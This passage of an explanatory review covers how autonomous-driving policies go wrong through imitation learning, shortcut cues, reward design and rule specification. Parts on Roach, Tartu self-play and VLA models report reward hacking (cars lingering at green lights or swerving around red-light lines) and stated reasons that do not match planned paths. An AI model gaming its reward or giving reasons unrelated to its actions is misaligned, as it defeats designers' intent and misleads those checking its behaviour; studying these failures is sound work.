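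An expert on call does not always help either. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case DAgger cannot improve on behaviour cloning. If one wrong action leads to a state the car cannot recover from, the expert's advice there is useless, and u is as large as the number of steps left in the drive. Lane keeping is usually more forgiving, because a car half a metre off centre can easily return if it has learned how.

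### Training on the model's own driving

Most end-to-end driving models still learn largely by imitation near the states that experts visit, according to *CRAFT* (2026). *RoG-DAgger* (2026) shows the resulting difference between training and driving in a model called SimLingo, using time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. SimLingo met substantially shorter times when driving in simulation than its training data contained.

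Developers now treat closed-loop training mainly as a second stage, after imitation. Simulation removes the danger from DAgger's second step. RoG-DAgger runs an expert program alongside the model, lets the expert take control when the model gets into trouble, and trains the model on what the expert then does. It times the takeover by projecting the vehicles' motion forward. If the expert steps in too early, the model never reaches the situations it needs to learn from, and if the expert steps in too late, the example may show a crash it could not avoid.

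Reinforcement learning needs no expert labels, but according to *OPTED* (2026), it requires a lot of computation for end-to-end models because it takes a very large number of trial steps and the simulator has to render camera images for each one. *OPTED* avoids rendering during those steps by using a teacher that works without rendered images. The teacher then labels the situations the camera-based model gets into, as in DAgger, so the simulator has far fewer images to render.

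Other methods use the human recording itself to correct the model. Two of them, CAT-K and RoaD, fine-tune a model on its own simulated drives while keeping those drives close to the human's path. RoaD's developers reported in 2025 that it raised a simulated driving score by 41% and cut collisions by 54%, which suggests that much of the remaining trouble came from situations missing from the original training. *Rectify, Don't Regret* drops the requirement to stay close. It lets a model that predicts vehicles' paths drift freely in training but keeps the recorded path as the target, so the model has to learn to return to it.

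The most detailed recipe concerns openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. *Lao Siji* (2026) starts from the model that openpilot's users already have and retrains it in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. It combines five kinds of example, including these four:

- human driving, with the recorded path as the target;
- human driving with the new inputs switched off, where the target is the original model's own plan, to preserve its existing behaviour;
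- situations from the model's own simulated drives, with a path supplied by a teacher;
- further situations from its own drives with no target at all, only penalties for approaching road edges, other road users and, in some cases, lane lines.

The examples without a target enter late in training, because a penalty rules out bad plans but doesn't show where to go. The whole process changed the network's weights by only 3.9%. This fits the view that the original model already had most of the skill but hadn't been taught to handle its own mistakes, although a small change in weights can produce a large change in behaviour.

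Each of these methods still needs someone to specify what a good recovery looks like, whether through a teacher, a recorded path or a set of penalties. The simulator also becomes part of the specification. *CRAFT* criticises methods that score alternative plans in a simulator whose traffic does not react, since a real driver might brake when the car cuts in. Its own method scores alternatives from situations the model has reached, then corrects the scores using the results of plans the model carries out. Some developers train without recorded traffic, using self-play, in which copies of the policy drive among one another.

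## Models that copy the car's own motion and ignore the road

Driving policies often receive the car's speed, recent path or last command in addition to camera images. In a recording, these additional inputs predict the driver's next action very well, because people seldom change what they are doing from one moment to the next.

Suppose a driver presses or releases the brake four times in a minute, and the recording holds ten decisions a second. Then 596 of the 600 decisions repeat the one before. A policy that always repeats the last decision is right 99.3% of the time, and its four errors come exactly when something on the road required a change. When this policy drives the car, the last decision is its own, so if it starts with the brake released, it never brakes.

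### The light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which extra information makes a network drive worse. Two networks of the same design are trained on the same recordings. One receives images of the view through the windscreen and of the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the network without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians. The other fails to, because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light stays off until it brakes.

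This fault is called causal confusion. The policy mistakes something that accompanies the driver's action for its cause. ALVINN's patch of grass was a similar cue, but it worked until the roadside changed. The brake light fails as a cue as soon as the policy takes over, because the light then responds to the policy's braking instead of the driver's.

De Haan and colleagues used the dashboard example only as an illustration, and ran their experiments on a toy problem called MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained one network on the ordinary observations and an identical one on observations that also included the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. In use, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well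 as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the extra number had lower error on the held-back demonstrations but scored lower in play.

The paper also reproduces a driving result that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game GTA V. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove worse, averaging 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and 2.94 interventions against 1.30. Results varied widely around these averages, but the policy that saw past positions did worse on every driving measure.

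A policy could match every recorded action and still depend on the brake light, so this is a failure of incomplete specification. If capability were the bottleneck, a closer fit to the data should have improved the driving.

### Searching for the real causes

A recording generally cannot show which inputs caused the driver's action. Finding out takes an experiment, such as switching on the dashboard brake light by hand to see whether the driver brakes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes a remedy that uses this idea to search for the inputs that caused the action.

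Let the observation X consist of n separate features. A guess at the causes is a list G of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature the policy may use. There are 2ⁿ such lists, and a single network f covers them all:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

The symbol ⊙ denotes item-by-item multiplication of the two lists, so a 0 in G sets the corresponding feature to 0. During training, G is random, and the network learns to act on whichever features remain.

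The search then picks a list, runs the matching policy for an episode and records the total reward. After each episode it fits a linear score ⟨w, G⟩ for each list G to the rewards so far. The weight wᵢ rises if policies that use feature i tend to do well. The search picks the next list with a probability proportional to exp⟨w, G⟩. Estimating n weights takes far fewer episodes than testing 2ⁿ lists. In a variant for cases with no reward, an expert supplies the right action in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most.

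On MountainCar and the hopping robot, a few tens of episodes were enough to identify the true causes and close most of the performance gap. The variant that queries an expert needed fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the robot to earn similar rewards. In the Atari games, running the policies restored full performance in two games and helped in the third, but querying the expert did not work.

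The method needs features that each represent one factor. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. A camera image also mixes factors together, and a street scene would be much harder to separate than the Atari screens, which a network split into 30 or 50 features. The search also has to run bad policies, which is harmless in Pong but dangerous in traffic, and the researchers did not test the method on driving.

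### Stopped cars and copied actions

A driving policy that receives the car's speed as an input can learn that a stationary car should stay stationary, because a car at a red light stands still for hundreds of recorded moments and pulls away in one. Felipe Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Their cars, tested in the open-source driving simulator CARLA, stopped for good reason and then failed to start again. They found that more training data could make the problem more common. As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image alone, so that its image features would have to contain some information about how fast to drive.

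Removing the speed reading does not help much if the policy sees several images in a row, because the change from one image to the next shows how the car is moving. Chuan Wen and colleagues called policies that exploit this "copycats" in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They trained a second network to recover the expert's previous action from the policy's internal features, and penalised the policy when that network succeeded. But a driver needs some of the same history, for instance to judge how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing, so they tried to remove only the information that does not help with the next action. They tested this on simulated robots.

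Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* used a blunter method, hiding the car's past path in half of the training examples and leaving only its current position. Otherwise, its developers reasoned, the planner might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, and would never begin to slow when driving by itself. Hiding the path at random makes the shortcut less reliable in training, but the planner can still use it on the road. In tests by de Haan and colleagues, this kind of random hiding helped on MountainCar and the robot, though less than their search did, and improved only one of the three Atari games.

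### Steering by the target point

A policy can also use route directions as a shortcut. Many policies in CARLA receive a target point, a coordinate farther along the planned route. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), Bernhard Jaeger and colleagues found that leading policies relied on this point to recover from drift. The point lies in the middle of the correct lane, so a car that heads for it returns to the lane without having to find the lane in the image. But if the next point lies beyond a bend, heading for it makes the car cut the corner.

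This casts some doubt on how well those policies had solved compounding errors, since policies that received only commands such as "turn left" lacked the same ability to recover. Jaeger and colleagues weakened the shortcut by changing how the network condensed its image features and by adding shifted and rotated camera views, much as Pomerleau had. They could not remove the target point, because the car has to follow its route.

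### A test that a planner could pass without cameras

Open-loop tests cannot expose these faults, because the recorded past always comes from a good driver. The tests on nuScenes rewarded these faults. The usual score there is the distance from the human's path over three seconds. If a car accelerates steadily at 0.2 metres per second squared, a plan that assumes constant speed is wrong by 0.1 metres after one second, 0.4 after two and 0.9 after three, an average of 0.47. Published planners score in the same range.

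*Is Ego Status All You Need?* (Zhiqi Li and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the weakness with a small network that received the car's own state, such as its speed and acceleration, and a navigation command, but no images. Its distance error on nuScenes was comparable to that of planners with a full set of cameras, and the easiest way to improve a planner's score was to give it the car's speed.

Closed-loop tests give a different ranking. *PixelPilot* (2026) lists results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA. AD-MLP, another planner without cameras, has a driving score of 18 out of 100 and succeeds on none of the routes. VAD, which uses cameras, scores 42 and succeeds on 15%, and PixelPilot scores 79 and succeeds on 59%.

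Researchers now often report nuScenes results with and without the car's state. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 0.50 metres with it and 0.55 without. The second version still gets some of this information, because readings from the car's internal data network influence the features that describe the scene, so the comparison understates how much the state contributes.

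### Taking the images away

Many recent planners are vision-language-action models. They start from a model trained on large collections of images and text, take in camera images and a written prompt, and produce a planned path, usually with some text about the scene. The original training data covers far more of the world than a driving dataset does, which might make these planners less dependent on the car's own motion. Several groups have tested this by removing inputs.

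He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested a 3-billion-parameter version of Impromptu-VLA, which receives one forward image and a prompt with the car's state and the last three seconds of history. They measured its error on nuScenes and its safety in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that stages likely collisions and scores the outcome from 0 to 5.

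| Image input | nuScenes error | NeuroNCAP score | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Removed | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Detail reduced by 90% | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| Scrambled in large blocks | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |

Without any image, the plans on nuScenes were only about two centimetres worse. The closed-loop score fell by 15%, and in one scenario with a stationary car ahead, the model slowed down with the image and drove on without it. The closed-loop figures are hard to interpret because the model crashed in three quarters of the scenarios even with its camera working, so its score had little room to fall. Scrambling the image improved the score. He and colleagues attributed this to more cautious driving, but it could also mean that differences of several percent are noise.

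*PixelPilot* compares three models by masking either the images or the car's state. The figures are average errors on nuScenes in metres.

| Model | Both inputs | Images only | Car's state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDrive | 0.33 | 1.98 | 0.36 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0.30 | 2.39 | 0.36 |
| PixelPilot | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Impromptu-VLA and PixelPilot have the same ordinary score, even though Impromptu-VLA plans almost as well without images and PixelPilot does not. This is the kind of underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. PixelPilot's developers attribute its reliance on images to their design, in which the model draws its path on the camera image and a fixed geometric step converts the path into metres. The column for images alone somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because a model that has always received the car's speed may not have needed to learn to estimate it.

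*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models trained for the study. A planner trained without images did as well as one trained to reason step by step about images. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the background facts supplied as text.

Other models depend heavily on camera images. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues blanked the cameras of four models, and the planned paths moved by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. The new paths were not necessarily worse, but the change shows that these planners do not ignore their cameras. In *AppleVLM* (2026), the driving score fell from 59.2 to 29.8 without camera images and to 2.6 with language input alone. Developers therefore have to measure this dependence for each model.

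Poor images can also make a model's answers less accurate and its confidence less reliable. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about driving scenes after adding glare, fog, blur and obstructions to the images. On questions from French driving-theory tests, accuracy never changed by much more than two percentage points. On questions about objects in nuScenes scenes, glare cut the accuracy of one general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 42% to 30%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 50 to 63 points. These tests measured only answers, and poor images might affect a model's driving plans more or less.

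### Stated reasons and planned paths

A model that writes "slow down for the pedestrian" before it plans a path appears to offer a check on shortcuts. The check works only if the text affects the path. Manalu and colleagues tested this by editing a model's own text, with the images unchanged, and measuring how far the path moved. Because any rewording might move it a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

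Δ = d(edited text) − d(paraphrase),

where d is the average distance between the new path and the original.

For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path more than changing its meaning did. When the researchers reversed ORION's stated decision, the path moved no more than it did for a paraphrase. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning. A contrary decision moved its path by 0.64 metres, about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting its text moved the path by less than a centimetre. The model could therefore plan almost the same path without its reasons, although wrong reasons could still change the path.

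They also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. AutoVLA's path went to the side given in its text in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, slightly less often than expected by chance. Neither figure is conclusive. AutoVLA's path barely responds to the meaning of its text, so the two may agree because both follow the navigation instruction. Alpamayo's text often describes a small nudge around an obstacle, and on a curving road a car can nudge left and still end up to the right of where it was pointing.

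*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify what matters in a scene. For example, at a green light with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and a van parked nearby, the light is a reason to proceed, the pedestrian would become a reason to stop if they stepped out, and the van is irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of 7,285 such questions correctly, compared with 45.8% expected from guessing. Scores on the questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of planned paths (r = −0.1), but with only 13 models, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction. Some of the lowest scores may also reflect poor formatting, because the researchers counted unparseable answers as wrong.

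Four of the driving models shared a language model with one of the general-purpose models in the test, and training them to drive had lowered their scores on the questions by 2 to 34 percentage points. Chembu and colleagues attribute the variation to reward design. Scores fell most where the reward tied the model's reasoning to recorded paths, and least where it graded answers separately.

More elaborate reasoning can also become a shortcut. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) trained small models to explain how an accident could have been avoided before choosing to stop, slow down or keep going. This mostly made the models more cautious. In videos with no accident, one model chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time with this training and 25% without it. Masking the object that caused an accident changed the models' decisions about as often as masking irrelevant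 objects or background, whereas people changed theirs mainly when the cause was masked. In a related test on nuScenes, the training cut the share of plans with a clear sideways movement from 8.9% to 3.1%. Most of the recorded driving is straight, so that change alone could improve the score.

There is also evidence that reasoning helps. In an open-loop test on nuScenes, PixelPilot's error was 0.41 metres without step-by-step reasoning and 0.30 with it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. PixelPilot's result is evidence only of the first.

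### Finding and removing the cues

Removing an input is the quickest way to find out whether a model uses it, but it also creates a situation that was absent from training, so a large change in the plan may reflect the unfamiliar situation more than dependence on the input. Editing one object out of a scene is less disruptive. Manalu and colleagues did this for several hundred objects that appeared in the models' stated reasons, and checked each edit by hand for traces such as the glow of a removed car's tail lights. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, but the planned path did not always match the new reasons. This method can test only the objects that researchers think to remove. A closed-loop test doesn't require them to guess the cue, because a policy that copies its own motion will fail whatever cue it uses, provided the route includes a situation where copying goes wrong,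 but the test doesn't identify the cue.

The simplest remedy is to withhold the car's state from the model, but it is easy to leave some of it in. In *VLG-Drive* (2026), the planner receives no speed or acceleration and learns to predict them instead, similar to the approach of Codevilla and colleagues. However, the prompt for its language model still includes the car's recent path, from which speed can be calculated.

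Another remedy uses records of where human drivers look. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) collected 71 minutes of simulated driving with eye tracking and trained a network to concentrate its activity on the same parts of the image. They report that its improvement over plain behaviour cloning was 76% larger than that of the next best method. The method assumes that drivers look only at what matters, which the researchers acknowledge is not always true. It also acts only on the image, so it cannot stop a network from relying on speed when that is supplied as a number.

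The training method of Tang and colleagues uses a formula from the theory of causation. Let S be the scene, Y the plan and Z the context, such as being at an intersection. Ordinary training learns how likely each plan is given the scene, P(Y | S), which mixes the effect of the scene with that of the contexts it usually appears in. The adjusted version is

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z),

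which weights each context by how common it is overall, instead of how common it is in scenes like s. Nobody has a full list of contexts, so the method groups the internal features of an already trained planner and uses the groups as a substitute. It has groups for objects, map elements and other vehicles but none for the car's own past motion, although the paper gives that as its leading example of a shortcut.

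Developers can train models that write out their reasons so that the text agrees with the planned path, or they can check that agreement while the car drives. Gammelli and Pavone report that their training made reasoning 4% and 18% more faithful than two existing methods did. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the two during driving. Closer agreement also carries a risk, because a false sentence would then steer the car. *GridDriver* (2026) reports changing a planner's path by editing its text, and warns that language can dominate visual evidence.

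The evidence on scale is mixed. Codevilla and colleagues found that extra data made the inertia problem worse, but in some tasks in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, enough extra demonstrations made up for the misleading input. Adding a second dataset lowered PixelPilot's error by 0.06 metres. The models in *CausalDriveBench* are mostly of similar size, so their results provide little evidence about much larger ones. Closed-loop results have improved a great deal, and in November 2026 Li and colleagues reported a driving score of 96.5 on Bench2Drive. AD-MLP scored 18 on that benchmark, which suggests that copying the car's own motion cannot explain a score of 96.5, though other shortcuts, such as steering by the target point, might still contribute.

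## Writing down good driving as rewards and rules

A recording shows what a driver did, but the network has to infer why. Designers can instead specify what they want by scoring the car's behaviour or giving it explicit rules. Scoring also helps with drift, because the policy trains on its own driving. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) notes that planners trained by imitation have done worse than those built from hand-written rules, but that the hand-written planners need a special rule for each unusual situation.

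### How a reward adds up

Reinforcement learning scores a policy by its total reward over a drive,

G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ the action and sₜ₊₁ the situation that follows. Most driving rewards are weighted sums, with terms for progress, comfort, legality and collisions. The weights work as exchange rates: they fix how much danger or discomfort a metre of progress is worth.

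The developers of the CARLA simulator published an early example in 2017. Their reward for each step was

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo,

where Δ means the change since the last step, d is the distance covered along the route in metres, v the speed in km/h, c the collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1, and s and o the shares of the car that are on the sidewalk and in the wrong lane. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out the totals for a one-kilometre route driven at 60 km/h. A completed drive earns 1,003 points, a drive that ends halfway in a crash earns 501, and a car that stays parked earns 0. Wrecking the car completely costs as much as a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress earns.

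### What was wrong with published rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, using eight checks.

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the reward favour a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash halfway above staying parked |
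| Does it tolerate more risk than people do? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Does the trained policy exploit a loophole? | One case, a racing car that kept to the centre of the track |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count |
| Does it count one outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers adjust it until the policy looked right? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
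| Does the paper state the whole problem? | 1 of 10 did |

Failing any of the first four checks means the reward is flawed, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

The first check concerns reward shaping, which means adding hints to make learning faster. For example, designers rewarded staying near the lane centre or penalised changing lanes. A penalty for lane changes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that the team studied in detail had this guarantee. Such hints remain common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a car could keep earning while parked.

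The third check looks for a break-even point. Let p be the share of drives a policy must complete for driving to earn the same, on average, as staying parked:

G_parked = p·G_completed + (1 − p)·G_crash.

If every crash happens halfway along a route of length L, the policy at that point covers (p/(1 − p) + ½)L per crash.

If an agent earns one point per metre and loses 1,000 points per crash, then on a one-kilometre route a completed drive earns 1,000, a crash halfway earns 500 − 1,000 = −500, and parking earns 0. Driving and parking have the same expected total when the probability of completing the drive is 1/3, or two crashes for every completed drive. Those three drives cover two kilometres, so the break-even rate is one crash per kilometre. A risk-neutral agent, which maximises only the expected total, chooses driving over parking whenever it crashes less often than once per kilometre.

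*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of one police-reported crash per about 829,000 km for American drivers. It also cites one crash per 24,800 km for ride-hailing in San Francisco, where the driving is harder and the count probably includes minor crashes. At one point per metre driven, the crash penalty would have to be 829 million points to cancel the reward earned between crashes at the national rate.

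Even with a low crash penalty, completing the drive earns more than crashing, so training should remove any crash the car can avoid without losing progress. The size of the penalty matters when driving more safely means making less progress. Under this reward, a 1% chance of a crash lowers the expected score by ten points, so the car does better by taking that risk whenever it gains more than ten metres of extra progress.

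Only two of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could score ranked a crash below parking. Under those two, driving scored the same as parking if the car crashed once every 1.02 km and once every 0.11 km, respectively. Even under the stricter one, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 and still score as well as parking, by the paper's rough estimate. One of the other seven rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

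A realistic penalty might teach an untrained policy never to move. Knox and colleagues propose starting training with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, though they did not test this. Even with better weights, designers would still have to decide what to measure. If progress means the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, since governments already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020.

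### Waiting at green lights

During training, Roach, a widely used planner for CARLA, receives a reward at every step for matching a target speed. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car keeps collecting reward. CARLA's lights have long red phases and short green ones, and Jaeger and colleagues found that the policy sometimes learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red. Many training runs got past this stage, but the final policies still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably so that they would arrive during the next red.

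Their replacement reward for each step is

rₜ = Cₜ × Πpₜ − T,

where Cₜ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. The factors pₜ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward for lesser faults, such as speeding. A major fault ends the drive, and T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. Since a whole route is worth only 100 points, waiting earns nothing.

When the researchers made each training batch four times larger, the driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100 with Roach's reward and rose from 21 to 38 with the new one. The fall was partly a training failure, because on many routes the policy learned not to drive even though driving would have earned more reward. After 300 million training steps, the policy with the new reward reached 64. A rule-based planner scored 73 on the same test, but it knew in advance which staged hazard was coming.

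The new reward still fails Knox and colleagues' second check. A crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while staying parked earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that a policy early in training would not lose points for setting off. A small T is reasonable in a simulator, where the best possible policy still completes the route without a crash, but the reward would be a poor measure of whether a car is safe enough for the road.

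### Self-play

In self-play, the other drivers improve along with the car, because they all run the same policy. Researchers at Apple used this method in their simulator, GIGAFLOW, to train a policy over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under ten days, without human driving data.

The reward has nine terms, covering waypoints, collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, lane position, forward speed, reversing, red lights and time. Reaching a waypoint adds 1 point. A collision at v metres per second subtracts α + 0.1v, where α is a random number between 0 and 3 chosen separately for each simulated driver. Running a red light subtracts between 0 and 1. Because the weights are random, cautious and reckless drivers share the same roads, and a driver cannot see the others' weights.

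The policy beat the best earlier results on three simulated benchmarks. In GIGAFLOW itself, with weights set for caution, it averaged over 3 million km between incidents, more than three times the American average between police-reported crashes. However, the other cars in the simulation ran the same cautious policy, and it has not driven a real car. The benchmarks also define good driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights and rewards progress.

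Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report a side effect they call impatience. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, here by a factor of 0.999 every 0.3 seconds. A ten-second wait reduces the value of everything ahead by about 3%, and a one-minute wait by about 18%. If the rest of the drive is worth 10 points, the short wait loses 0.3 points and the long one 1.8, more than the largest penalty for running the light. The team therefore kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training, and found that the policy also waited at longer lights in the benchmarks.

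Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. In their simulator, a red light is a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car loses points for touching it. Some cars learned to drive around the line by swinging into the oncoming lane. This behavior, known as reward hacking, accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected in CARLA. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training reward did not penalize.

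The reward had no term for yielding. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, no cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome of one encounter. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped 39% of the time. The team proposes a penalty for driving through the junction on red, but has not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded.

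Limited capability may explain part of the problem, since these networks were a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and drove worse overall. GIGAFLOW's policy rarely ran red lights in CARLA. Sisask and colleagues believe its red-light reward was much like theirs, and they cannot explain the difference. Driving around the line is still a specification failure, because a policy could do it and satisfy this reward perfectly.

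Cars that train only with each other may also settle on habits that people do not share. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They then added a penalty for departing from a second policy, which they had trained by behaviour cloning on 30 minutes of human driving:

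loss = L_RL + λ·E[D(π_human ‖ π)].

Here L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, D measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the human-like ones, and λ sets the weight on D. The average is over situations that the learning policy itself gets into. In replayed human traffic, the policy was at fault in a collision in 0.7% of drives, down from 2.1%, but it left the road in 1.4%, up from 0.6%. The replayed drivers could not react to the policy, so this tests only how it responds to them. *SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar anchor from a much larger model of human driving.

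Self-play can also supply the expert for DAgger. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), an end-to-end model trained with a GIGAFLOW policy as its expert scored 14.6 points higher than a behaviour-cloned model in a closed-loop test.

### A formula for following distance

Explicit rules let an engineer check a plan regardless of how the planner learned to drive. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed the best-known set, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes it as rules that would lead to zero accidents if every car followed them, while still permitting assertive driving.

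Its rule for following another car assumes the worst case. The car ahead, at speed v_f, brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The car behind, at speed vᵣ, accelerates at a for a response time ρ, then brakes at b_min or harder. The smallest safe gap is

d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)).

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The car behind covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 while braking, and the car ahead needs 25 metres to stop. The safe gap is therefore 40.4 metres.

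*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that cars following this rule do not collide, within the model's assumptions about motion. The usual objection is to the assumed braking values. If the road is wet and the car behind manages only 3 m/s², it needs 58.8 metres, so a car that kept the prescribed gap would hit the one in front. Assuming weak braking everywhere would prevent that, but in dense traffic other drivers would fill the longer gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the values and can vary them with road conditions. The car must then recognise the conditions correctly, which the proof assumes it does.

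### Ranked rules

A following-distance rule covers one situation, and rules for different situations can conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the developer nuTonomy used on its cars. Each rule scores how badly an outcome violates it, and a rulebook ranks the rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates a higher-ranked rule less. Because the rules are ranked and not weighted, no amount of progress can make up for a collision.

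Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane beside a solid centre line. Waiting keeps the car on its side of the line but delays it by ten minutes. Passing delays it by ten seconds but puts it over the line for 12 metres. If the rule about the line outranks the rule about delay, the car waits, even if the delay lasts a day. If the ranking is reversed, the car may cross a solid line to save a second.

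The objection to a fixed order is that it handles conflicts and exceptions badly, and traffic law is full of both. Censi and colleagues assume that objectives will conflict, so they make the priorities explicit and easy to revise. The ranking can be partial, and they derive which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints. A designer could also write exceptions into the rules themselves, but would have to think of each one. For example, a rule could ignore a line crossing when a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, but not when the vehicle is a stopped school bus.

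### Tesla's rolling stops

Copying people and obeying the law can require different behaviour. At a stop sign with nobody around, many drivers slow to walking pace and carry on. From October 2020, Tesla's driver-assistance software Full Self-Driving (Beta) could do the same. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) presents this as a designed function, with seven conditions:

- the setting was switched on;
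- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- its speed was below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars nearby;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature. After meeting twice in January 2022 with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the company recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature with a software update.

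Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022), but Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, called the rolling-stop function a safety defect. The software had worked as specified. The fault was in the specification, which allowed cars to roll through stop signs even though the law forbids it.

The policy from Tartu, which was trained without human data, also stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching. Its reward covered progress and collisions but did not cover obeying the sign. Removing human examples would therefore not necessarily have prevented this behavior.

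In February 2023, under pressure from regulators, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the software because it could drive incorrectly around intersections and did not always follow speed limits, according to Fortune (2023).

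## Situations the designers left out and the people meant to catch them

A set of recordings, a reward or a rulebook covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. Sometimes a familiar thing looks unusual, such as a person lying on the ground or the side of a lorry against a bright sky. Sometimes the software has no category or rule for a thing, as with the invented car that had no rule for trams. The car can also be outside its operational design domain, for instance when a driver uses freeway software on a road with junctions.

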